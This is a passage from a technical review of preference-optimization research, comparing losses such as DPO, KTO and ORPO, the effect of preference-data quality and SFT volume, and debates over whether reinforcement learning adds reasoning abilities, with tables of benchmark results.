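At 1.5B, the scores span 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 on MATH, where SFT scored 27.0%, SimPO 26.7%, KTO 26.6%, SGRPO 26.6% and DPO 26.5%. The standard error of each MATH score is about 0.6 points, so these differences are too small to rank the methods, although Li says that the ranking changes, with SimPO rising from last on GSM8K to second on MATH.

Li infers that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task the model was trained on. A simpler explanation is that training on GSM8K had almost no effect on MATH scores, so the choice of loss could make little difference there. The paper doesn't report the starting model's MATH score, which would show whether this is right. On three general benchmarks for which it does report the starting model's scores, that model averaged 59.3% and the trained models averaged between 59.0% and 59.5%.

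Testing whether losses differ on competition problems requires training on such problems. When Gorbatovski and colleagues did this with a 14B model, pairwise losses beat pointwise ones by 3.8 points on a subset of MATH. The 0.54-point spread is therefore poor evidence that the choice of loss is unimportant for harder mathematics.

### An older comparison with invented mistakes

Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024), in *PORT*, also trained on GSM8K, but they made their rejected answers by corrupting digits. If a correct step says that Natalia sold 48/2 = 24 clips in May, the rejected version might say that she sold 32/4 = 19. They first fine-tuned Falcon2-11B on the correct steps and then compared four losses:

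| Training | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Base model | 54.7 |
| SFT | 55.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 58.9 |
| IPO | 56.4 |
| ORPO | 55.4 |
| KTO | 54.6 |

The losses are 4.3 points apart, with DPO ahead, but DPO also had an advantage in tuning. Lahlou and colleagues searched for its learning rate, number of epochs and $\beta$, then reused the first two for IPO and KTO. ORPO did best with a learning rate 800 times smaller than DPO's and scored almost the same as SFT, so its best run may have barely changed the model. Lahlou and colleagues also chose settings by accuracy on the test set, which favours the method with the largest search.

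With DPO fixed, the score ranged from 51.4% to 59.3% depending on how the rejected answers were made and how many were used. That 7.9-point range is nearly twice the range between losses, though it comes from nine datasets, while the range between losses comes from only four losses. The worst dataset used three rejected steps, written by a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, for each correct one, and left the model worse than before any training.

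### Keeping the correct answer probable

A larger effect of the loss appears in work by Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They sampled 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem from Llama-2-70B-Chat and paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that didn't. Then they trained on these pairs with DPO plus one extra term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

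The added term is the SFT loss on the chosen answer, averaged over its tokens. They set $\alpha$ to 1 and ran a similar comparison on MATH and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |
| DPO with the added term | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |

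With the same pairs and the same starting model, the added term raised the score by 11.3 points on GSM8K and 5.3 on MATH. The 2-point gain on ARC-Challenge is within the noise. Doubling the number of pairs added only 1.7 points on GSM8K, while a second round, with new pairs from the improved model, added 4.9. In this experiment, one change to the loss improved results more than either change to the data. Each figure comes from a single training run, but an 11-point gain is too large to be explained by the choice of test questions.

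In Pang and colleagues' GSM8K runs, DPO widened the gap between the two answers both with and without the added term. Plain DPO made the correct solutions less probable, but the version with the added term made them more probable, which may explain its better scores.

In the example pair from earlier, the margin was 3 and the chosen answer had 40 tokens. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down, each with strength 0.043. The new term adds 1/40, or 0.025, to the upward push only. If the margin reached 30, DPO's push would fall to 0.005 while the new term's stayed at 0.025, so late in training the model would mostly be learning to write the correct solution.

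The two best variants in Li's experiment fit this explanation. ORPO includes an SFT term, and DPOP, as originally defined, penalises the model when the chosen answer becomes less probable than under the reference model. Li's table describes DPOP differently, though, so Li may have tested a different loss. Both variants scored about 4 points higher than DPO but narrowly failed the corrected significance test.

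A likelihood (SFT) term in the loss can also preserve arithmetic ability when the preference data is about something else. Meng and colleagues tested their chat models on GSM8K and found that most losses lowered the score. In the Llama Instruct setup, the starting model scored 68.7%. Models trained with the four losses that contain an SFT term (RRHF, SLiC, CPO and ORPO) scored between 64.6% and 67.4%, while those trained with the five other losses scored between 43.9% and 58.2%. There was also no overlap between the two groups on Llama Base, but there was on both Mistral models.

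The protection may come from changing the model less. On Llama Instruct, the four losses that preserved arithmetic raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by between 1 and 5 points, and the other five raised them by between 7 and 19. ORPO scored higher on chat without its SFT term, which also fits this explanation. A developer who picks a loss by its chat results could therefore choose one that is poor for mathematics, and vice versa.

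The same term may help on reasoning tasks and hurt on chat because a solution with the right final answer is usually worth imitating, whereas the chosen answer in a chat dataset may only be the better of two mediocre ones. Pang and colleagues were unsure whether their method would work for tasks with no clear best answer, or whether it needs the extra term when the answers come from other models.

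### Later work on reasoning

The combined loss, which adds an SFT term to DPO, is now a standard option. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it for reasoning and gives the setting for it in TRL, a widely used training library. Researchers also keep proposing new losses. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that people judge an unfinished solution by where they expect it to lead. Their loss scores each step by its regret, or how far it falls short of the best available choice, and accounts for the model that wrote the rest of the solution. They report consistent gains on mathematics.

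Such gains are hard to compare across papers, partly because the settings vary so much. For mathematical reasoning, *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-8}$ for both DPO and KTO, a twentieth of Li's, and gave each loss its own $\beta$.

Li's advice to prefer SFT for small models doesn't carry over to every reasoning task either. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) reports that DPO scored higher than SFT at 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters when models were trained to produce formal reasoning that a solver can check. At 4B, both models solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. DPO solved only 25 more that SFT missed, and SFT solved 8 that DPO missed. The more consistent gain was in reliability, with DPO raising the rate of verified-correct answers by 4.6 points at 27B.

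Losses with similar GSM8K scores can also differ widely on other tests. In *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, five losses scored between 36.4% and 37.8% on GSM8K with Mistral-7B, too close to separate. On the science questions in ARC, DPO scored 22.7%, roughly chance level, while the other four scored about 60%. DPO also fell far behind on two broader tests of knowledge and reasoning. The paper's proposed correction raised DPO's ARC score to 60.9% and changed its GSM8K score by less than a point.

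## How much does the preference data change the result under a fixed loss?

Most of the experiments so far varied the loss and kept the preference data fixed. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) instead varied the data and kept the loss fixed. It trained eight models on each of five public datasets, using a version of DPO that divides each answer's log-probability by its length. Each model's learning rate, $\beta$ and number of passes over the data stayed the same across datasets. The table gives average scores over 14 benchmarks in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and instruction following.

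| Preference data | Pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 55,000 | 50.16 | 58.11 |
| HelpSteer | 10,700 | 50.44 | 57.02 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,000 | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| ORPO mix | 44,000 | 52.09 | 58.52 |
| TuluDPO | 273,000 | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix | 190,000 | 56.04 | 62.05 |

TuluDPO is the general-purpose dataset behind Tülu 3. The ORPO mix shares its name with a loss, but it works with any pairwise loss. Djuhera and colleagues built UltraMix by selecting from the other five datasets.

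For Llama, DPO adds 0.07 points with the weakest dataset and almost 6 with UltraMix, so whether DPO helps at all depends on the dataset. The benchmark sizes imply a standard error of roughly half a point on each average, so Llama's gains from the code pairs and HelpSteer could be noise. Its gains from TuluDPO and UltraMix are too large to be noise.

An average change near zero can also result from large gains and losses that cancel out. The code pairs, which contrast working programs with copies containing planted bugs, raised Llama's HumanEval score from 57.9% to 70.7% but lowered its score on the ARC science questions from 55.0% to 45.1%.

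TuluDPO was the best of the five existing datasets for all eight models, beating the worst by 1.9 to 5.2 points. UltraMix added another 1.1 to 2.5 points. Some datasets made models worse; the code pairs, for example, lowered the average score of SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters) from 34.0 to 32.6.

The comparison favours TuluDPO in two ways. For Llama and Qwen, Djuhera and colleagues used the settings that the Tülu 3 developers had chosen for TuluDPO, and didn't tune them for the other datasets. They also made a single pass over each dataset in batches of 128 pairs, which gives about 2,100 updates on TuluDPO but about 80 on HelpSteer. HelpSteer's poor result may therefore be due to very short training rather than bad pairs.

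### How UltraMix was built

Djuhera and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B label every prompt by topic, difficulty and clarity. The reward model FsfairX then scored both answers in each pair. In four of the five datasets, it gave the chosen answer the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. That share was higher for the code pairs, probably because a planted bug is easier to spot than a slightly less helpful paragraph.

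They kept a pair if its prompt was clear and not very easy, and if the reward model agreed with the label. Then they removed duplicate prompts and the pairs whose chosen answers scored lowest (the bottom quarter in most datasets, the bottom 80% for code). Training on the remaining 170,000 pairs gave average scores of 54.16 for Llama and 60.48 for Qwen, only slightly better than training on TuluDPO. Both models did worse on IFEval and code than they did with TuluDPO.

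Djuhera and colleagues concluded that the filters had removed too many examples that teach instruction following. They put back 17,000 mathematics and code pairs, which raised the averages to 55.36 and 61.62. They then added 3,000 pairs whose prompts asked for information or reasoning, accepting some prompts of only average clarity. This raised the averages to 56.04 and 62.05, and both models now beat their TuluDPO versions on IFEval.

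The 0.7-point gain in Llama's average may come from a wider change in the data mix at this last step, since 3,000 pairs, less than 2% of the data, seem too few to explain it. TuluDPO's share of the mix rose from 76% to 81%, or about 12,000 more pairs, while UltraFeedback lost about 9,000.

UltraMix also contains information that its five source datasets lack, because the reward model FsfairX had learned from several other sets of preference labels. UltraMix's lead over TuluDPO therefore comes partly from extra supervision. A developer working in an area with no good reward model couldn't easily reproduce that lead.

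### The cost of wrong labels

Reward models make mistakes too, so a reward model's disagreement with 25% of the labels doesn't mean that 25% of the labels are wrong. If the labels and the reward model were each right 85% of the time, with independent errors, they would agree on 74.5% of pairs, which is about what Djuhera and colleagues observed. Dropping the disputed pairs would then cut the share of wrong labels from 15% to 3%.

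To measure the benefit, they removed the disputed pairs from each of the five datasets and retrained Llama and Qwen on the rest. The average score rose in all ten cases, by 0.5 to 1.5 points, even though the models had fewer pairs to learn from. With TuluDPO, Llama went from 53.96 to 54.94 and Qwen from 59.56 to 60.48. Removing the disputed pairs was therefore enough to get 47% of UltraMix's lead over TuluDPO for Llama and 37% for Qwen, without topic labels or mixing datasets.

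The same filter did badly when it was the only selection applied to the pool of all five datasets. Llama averaged 51.74, two points below its average with unfiltered TuluDPO. The pool includes four datasets weaker than TuluDPO, and cleaner labels probably couldn't make up for a worse mixture of prompts and answers.

Keeping only the pairs with the largest differences in reward did not work either. When Djuhera and colleagues kept the 40% of pairs with the widest gaps in HelpSteer3, a newer dataset, both models did worse on both benchmark collections. All four scores improved when they kept every pair in which the response labelled as better got the higher reward, however small the gap.

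### Better chosen answers or worse rejected ones

Pan and colleagues also tested directly whether the quality of the chosen answers limits what DPO can achieve, as their theorem implies. They collected five answers to each prompt and had a 27-billion-parameter reward model rank them as best, high, medium, low and worst. Then they trained Tülu 3 8B SFT, the checkpoint from which Tülu 3's own preference training begins, on different combinations of these answers. They used 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, and 41,633 from UltraFeedback. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three seeds.

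| Chosen / rejected | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Best / worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best / low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best / medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best / high | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| High / worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Medium / worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| Low / worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

On UltraFeedback, changing the chosen answer moves the win rate by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected answer moves it by at most 2.9. For comparison, the eight losses that Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned on UltraFeedback with Llama 8B differed by up to 7.5 points on the same benchmark.

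Improving the chosen answer also widens the quality gap between it and the rejected one, so this table can't show whether the better answer or the wider gap helps. Pan and colleagues therefore built six more UltraFeedback datasets that vary the chosen answer's quality and the gap separately. The first two columns below are in the reward model's units.

| Average score of chosen answers | Average gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
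|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

Raising the chosen answers' score by 2.2 units, while the gap between chosen and rejected answers stayed at about 3.5, added 8.7 points, or about 4 points per unit. With the chosen answers unchanged, widening the gap by 1.6 units added only 1.4 points, and widening it by 3.2 units added 0.8.

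This is good evidence that, for chat, the quality of the chosen answers matters more than the gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers, at least over these ranges. The evidence is much weaker for other skills. GSM8K scores stayed between 78.6% and 80.8% across all the UltraFeedback combinations in the first table, with no clear trend. The reward model that ranked the answers and the AlpacaEval 2 judge may also favour some of the same features, in which case part of the effect on the win rate comes from training the model to produce those features.

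When Pan and colleagues fine-tuned the same checkpoint on the best UltraFeedback answers alone, without rejected answers, it reached 35.8%, against 36.5% for DPO on the best and worst answers. This result is consistent with good chosen answers accounting for most of the improvement.

### Learning from answers weaker than the model's own

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They argue that a model can learn from a pair of poor answers as long as one is better than the other, even if imitating the better one would make the model worse.

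Geng and colleagues began their main experiment with the same Tülu 3 8B SFT checkpoint and the prompts from TuluDPO. The original TuluDPO answers came from strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, and grading them with GPT-4o cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead used Qwen 2.5 3B to write every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B to write every rejected one, treating the larger model's answer as better without checking. They also tried two other pairs of small models.

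| Model | Average of 11 benchmarks | GSM8K | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 45.8 | 66.2 | 44.2 | 7.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.5 | 77.7 | 64.0 | 17.8 |
| Starting model | 57.2 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 12.2 |
| + Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 83.4 | 78.6 | 36.1 |
| + Llama 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 81.5 | 75.0 | 24.9 |
| + Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 79.8 | 72.5 | 15.8 |
| + TuluDPO | 63.0 | 84.2 | 80.4 | 32.8 |

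The best of these datasets matched TuluDPO, although GPT-4o gave its chosen answers a lower average grade (3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44). In a similar experiment on OLMo 2 7B, another open model, data of this kind also matched the model's official preference data.

However, Qwen 3B is weak only on average. It beats the starting model on seven of the eleven benchmarks and scores 63.1% on MATH against the starting model's 31.2%, so some of the improvement could come from imitating a model that is better at maths. IFEval is a cleaner test because Qwen 3B scores 7.3 points below the starting model there, and training on its answers still raised the starting model's score by 7.3 points. Similarly, Qwen 1.5B is almost ten points behind on GSM8K, but the model trained to prefer its answers gained 3.8 points.

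Geng and colleagues compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning on weak answers, keeping only the UltraFeedback answers from models clearly weaker than Llama 3.2 3B. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks before this training, 56.1 after fine-tuning on the chosen answers, and 64.5 after DPO on the pairs.

A test with bold headings shows why this can happen. Llama 3.2 3B averages 5.9 bold headings per answer. Fine-tuning on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, consistent with imitation. DPO with three-heading answers as chosen and two-heading answers as rejected raised it to 81.1, making nearly every word a heading. With the labels reversed, it fell to 1.1. DPO pushed the model in the direction of the difference between chosen and rejected answers, far beyond anything in the data.

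This result conflicts with a second theorem by Pan and colleagues, which states that a step of DPO training doesn't change the probability of an answer that never appears in the data. The proof assumes that training can adjust each answer's probability separately. In a real network, all answers share the same parameters, so training on a preference for three headings over two can make an answer with 81 headings more likely.

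Geng and colleagues also prove a result for a much simpler learner, a linear classifier that sorts random points into two classes. Let $\theta^*$ be the correct classifier's vector of weights, and let $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ be the weights of a better and a worse teacher. The student learns to prefer the better teacher's labels to the worse one's. On average, each update moves it in the direction

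$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

The better teacher's vector lies closer to $\theta^*$, so the difference between the teachers' vectors points partly towards $\theta^*$, however bad both teachers are. The difference also contains the teachers' errors. With many dimensions, those errors are usually almost perpendicular to the student's, so they rarely make the student's mistakes worse if training stops early enough. If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of such teacher pairs will improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. The proof assumes the teachers' errors are random, but language models trained on similar text may well make related mistakes.

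The labels in this recipe are noisy because the smaller model sometimes writes the better answer. GPT-4o's labels matched them 80.5% of the time. Yet when Geng and colleagues used GPT-4o's labels instead, the average was 62.9, slightly below the original 63.4. This seems to conflict with the gains Djuhera and colleagues got from removing disputed pairs. A possible explanation is that many disputed pairs are near-ties, so a model learns little from them with either label and does better without them.

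Geng and colleagues also changed the loss while keeping the data fixed. SimPO, with its settings tuned separately, averaged 62.4 on the best weak dataset, one point below DPO. Under DPO, the highest and lowest averages among the three weak datasets were 4.1 points apart.

### When chosen quality matters and when the gap is enough

Pan et al. and Geng et al. disagree less than their headline claims suggest. Both started from the same checkpoint and used DPO, and each found some of what the other emphasises. In Pan et al.'s experiment, training on the poorest UltraFeedback pairs (low over worst) raised the win rate from 12.7% to 25.8%, which is 55% of the gain from the best pairs. In Geng et al.'s, chosen answers from Qwen 1.5B, which is much weaker than the starting model, gave only a third of the gain from Qwen 3B's answers.

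Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets by pairing seven Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in every combination. Performance rose with the gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers until the gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Performance also rose with the quality of the chosen answers until they were about as good as the starting model's own, after which better answers added little.

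These two plateaus could reconcile the findings. Even Pan's narrowest gap was 1.34 reward units, which under the Bradley-Terry model means that a judge would prefer the chosen answer 79% of the time. If that gap was already wide enough, widening it further would do little, as Pan found. And if Pan's lower tiers were worse than the starting model's own answers, improving them should have helped a lot, as it did. One could check this by scoring the starting model's answers with the same reward model.

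The choice of benchmark explains some of the rest. Pan's large effects are on AlpacaEval 2, while Geng's plateau is in an average of eleven tests, most of which have little to do with chat. But this can't explain everything, because Geng's weak pairs also beat TuluDPO on AlpacaEval 2, by 36.1% to 32.8%, despite their lower-rated chosen answers. My guess is that it may have helped that all the chosen answers came from one model and all the rejected ones from another, so the two answers differed in a similar way in every pair.

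Training on very good answers can even do harm if the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected answers is small. When the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chosen answers and the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected answers, both became less probable during training, and the trained model ended up worse than it started. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was unlearning good behaviour, since even the rejected answers were much better than its own. A loss with an SFT term, like the one that helped Pang and colleagues on mathematics, might prevent this by keeping the chosen answers probable. If so, the best dataset would depend on the loss.

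### Number of pairs and range of prompts

None of these three studies varied only the number of pairs, so the evidence on size is indirect. UltraMix is 30% smaller than TuluDPO but did better on all eight models, and it cut Llama's training time from 11 GPU-hours to 8. The ORPO mix beat the larger UltraFeedback on both Llama and Qwen. So a larger dataset isn't always better, but these datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and labels.

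For a particular skill, the number of relevant preference pairs may matter more than the total number. Djuhera and colleagues suggest this for mathematics. A rough way to test it is to estimate the number of mathematics pairs in each dataset by multiplying the dataset's size by its share of mathematics prompts. The scores are for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Preference data | Mathematics pairs (approx.) | MATH | GSM8K |
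|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 12.1 | 76.2 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 0 | 15.1 | 76.4 |
| HelpSteer | 350 | 14.9 | 76.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 2,200 | 18.8 | 78.5 |
| ORPO mix | 12,800 | 20.4 | 82.0 |
| TuluDPO | 45,600 | 22.7 | 79.5 |

MATH scores rise with the number of mathematics pairs, but with sharply diminishing returns. TuluDPO has about twenty times as many as UltraFeedback, and training on it gives a score only 3.9 points higher. On GSM8K, the ORPO mix gave the best result, although it has fewer than a third as many mathematics pairs as TuluDPO. The code pairs also raised the MATH score by 3 points, so some of the gain does not come from mathematics prompts.

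The choice of prompts can matter more than the quality of the answers. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, the best pairs from Open Assistant 2 gave a win rate of 20.9%, below the 25.8% from the poorest pairs in UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback had nine times as many prompts, on different subjects. Each answer's tier is also relative to other answers to the same prompt, so a "low" answer in UltraFeedback could be better than a "best" one in Open Assistant 2.

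Prompts also limit which differences a pair of answers can show. Geng and colleagues measured how often their models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. The starting model scored 90.1%. The score fell to 79.1% after training on TuluDPO and to 74.7% after training on the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, which had done best on the general benchmarks. Geng and colleagues point out that Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, so the chosen answers may have been less safe than the rejected ones. That can't fully explain the drop, because training on answers from Llama 3B and 1B also lowered the score, to 82.0%, even though Llama 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 1B. All three datasets used the same prompts, and Geng and colleagues suspect that too few of them bring out a useful difference between safe and unsafe answers.

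## How much is settled by the base model and supervised fine-tuning?

The claim that the base model matters more than the loss can mean that the starting model largely determines the final score, or that it determines how much preference training can add. A study can support either one without the other. Djuhera and colleagues trained two models on the same TuluDPO pairs. Qwen 7B was 6.5 points ahead of Llama 8B before preference training and 5.6 points ahead after it. Preference training added only 3.0 points to Qwen and 3.9 to Llama, so Qwen's final lead came entirely from earlier stages.

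Checkpoints with the same starting score can also improve by very different amounts under the same training. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the same reinforcement learning to two OLMo checkpoints that both solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. In their best runs, one reached 8.5% and the other 55%.

A preference loss can only affect how much a model improves during preference training. Final scores also reflect everything that happened before it, so the effect of the loss will look small when compared with differences in final score.

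### The same recipe on different starting models

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran their eight losses on three base models, with the same SFT data and preference pairs. The table shows each SFT checkpoint's score and the best score any loss achieved from it.

| Base model | AlpacaEval 2: SFT | Best loss | Arena-Hard: SFT | Best loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.0 | 11.4 | 1.4 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.3 | 28.3 | 2.6 | 21.5 |
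| Mistral 7B | 6.9 | 24.5 | 2.4 | 22.3 |

On Arena-Hard, the three checkpoints started within 1.2 points of each other and finished up to 15.5 points apart. So the gain depended heavily on the starting model, but SFT scores were a poor predictor of it.

Most of that effect comes from including a much smaller model. Llama 8B and Mistral 7B are close in size, and their best scores differ by 3.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.8 on Arena-Hard. On Llama 8B, scores across the eight losses span 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 8.0 on Arena-Hard, so a developer choosing between these two models could give up more points by picking a poor loss than by picking the wrong model. Across the four pairwise losses alone, scores span 1.5 and 2.5 points, so the choice of model matters more than the choice of loss on AlpacaEval 2 but less on Arena-Hard.

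Measuring gains in points also exaggerates the difference between the small model and the larger ones, because a win rate near zero rises slowly even when the answers are improving. Llama 8B gained 3.5 times as many points on Arena-Hard as Llama 3B, but only about 1.4 times as much in log-odds, the scale of Bradley-Terry scores.

In the mathematics experiments, the starting model mattered less. These are average scores over six benchmarks:

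| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.4 | 22.2 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 19.4 | 24.0 | 32.8 |

The base models were 6 points apart. SFT reduced the gap to 1.8 points, and DPO then added 8.0 points to the smaller model and 8.8 to the larger. Some of the original gap may have come from how the models presented their answers. SFT raised the 7B model's GSM8K score from 22% to 67%, a larger gain than one would expect if it were only learning arithmetic from 78,000 worked solutions.

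SFT can also do damage that preference training doesn't repair. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model averaged 2.9%, and SFT cut this to 0.8%. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried twelve preference losses on that checkpoint, counting the extra matched pairs, and the best reached 1.4%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, though, so one or two of them could account for the whole difference.

### How much supervised fine-tuning is enough?

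To measure the effect of SFT volume, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1% (2,079 conversations), 3%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% (207,865 conversations) of UltraChat. They then applied all eight losses to each of the seven checkpoints and to the base model, and compared length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

Most losses reached at least 95% of their full-data score with 5–10% of the conversations. DPO scored 26.8% with all the data, and 95% of that score is about 1.3 points lower. The four pairwise losses differ by roughly the same amount, so cutting the SFT data by 90% lowers the score about as much as choosing the weakest pairwise loss over the strongest.

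The ranking of the losses changed with less SFT data. With between 1% and 5% of the data, DPO and IPO did best. At 3%, ASFT, which came last on the full data, beat the other pointwise losses as well as ORPO and SimPO. Pairwise losses had a general advantage only above 5%. DPO and IPO are the two pairwise losses that use a reference model, and this may help when the starting model is still unsteady. But Gorbatovski and colleagues reused the settings that had worked best on the full-data checkpoint, and some losses may have needed different ones.

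The experiment varied the amount of SFT data but not its quality, and it measured only chat performance. UltraFeedback's chosen answers also demonstrate how to respond to a user, so preference training may have made up for some of the missing SFT. A skill that the preference pairs don't cover might need far more than 20,000 SFT examples.

The effect of the choice of SFT data is less clear. The test of ORPO's SFT term used UltraFeedback's chosen answers instead of UltraChat in the SFT stage, and DPO scored 3.4 points lower than it did from the UltraChat checkpoint. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, the same change lowered ORPO's score by only about 0.7 points and raised ASFT's by about 4. These figures are rough because the tuning differed between the two experiments, but they suggest that the best SFT data may depend on the loss.

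### Does later training add abilities or bring them out?

If post-training mostly makes a model more likely to use abilities it already has, the base model limits what any loss can achieve. Researchers have debated this mainly for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested it with a measure called pass@k. They sampled $k$ answers to each problem and counted the problem as solved if at least one was correct. A model that succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt solves a problem within $k$ attempts with probability

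$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts, and training raises this rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%. But with 128 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model can solve only one.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern when they compared Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B, with versions trained by GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. The trained models were better at $k=1$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at $k=128$. In another run, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256.

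The choice of algorithm made very little difference when Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six reinforcement-learning algorithms, including PPO and GRPO. They measured how far each trained model's pass@1 fell short of the base model's pass@256, and the shortfall was between 42.6 and 43.9 points for all six. This is some of the best evidence that the starting model matters more than the algorithm, although it concerns reinforcement learning and not preference losses.

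By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B beat its base model at every $k$ that Yue and colleagues tested. It was trained to imitate the long worked solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. When the chosen answers in preference data come from a stronger model, as many of those in TuluDPO do, preference training resembles this imitation and may add something new. The base model's ceiling seems more likely to apply when both answers come from the model itself.

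### Replies to the ceiling argument

One objection is that a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and 256 attempts give it many chances to do so. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore proposes a stricter measure that also assesses the reasoning, and argues that reinforcement learning does improve it. Yue and colleagues had checked for lucky guesses by hand, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the base model's results on GSM8K, but they could check only a handful of problems on AIME 2024.

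Another reply is that the training runs were too short. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training narrows what the model can solve by concentrating on answers it already favours, but that prolonged training then leads it to explore and widens the range again. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but as training went on, a larger number that had been solvable no longer were. Training only on problems that the model had failed eight times out of eight raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on problems it usually solved could lower pass@256. The choice of problems may therefore matter more than the length of the run.

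The clearest case of a new ability comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025). On one family of synthetic programming puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test problems with 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all of them. This is hard to describe as making existing solutions more likely, at least in practice.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) may reconcile these results. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had covered the task only lightly and the training problems were just beyond what the model could already do. Standard mathematics and coding tests don't meet the first condition, because pretraining data contains many similar problems, but synthetic puzzles can meet both.

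The evidence as of 2026 suggests that on familiar benchmarks, with open models of up to 32 billion parameters and modest training budgets, most of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from the model using its existing abilities more reliably. Preference losses are usually tested under these same conditions. The evidence no longer supports a general claim that reinforcement learning can't add abilities.

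### Random rewards that improve Qwen

If training mostly brings out existing abilities, even a bad training signal might help. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), including Lambert, tested this in *Spurious Rewards*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500, and varied only the rule for rewarding its answers.

| Reward given for | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
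| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 13.8 |

On Qwen, rewards assigned at random gave almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. But Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models generally stayed flat or got worse with random or wrong rewards, and improved clearly only when the reward was informative. Someone who tested only Qwen might have concluded that the reward hardly matters.

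Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before any reinforcement learning, the model did this in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and made up the output. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

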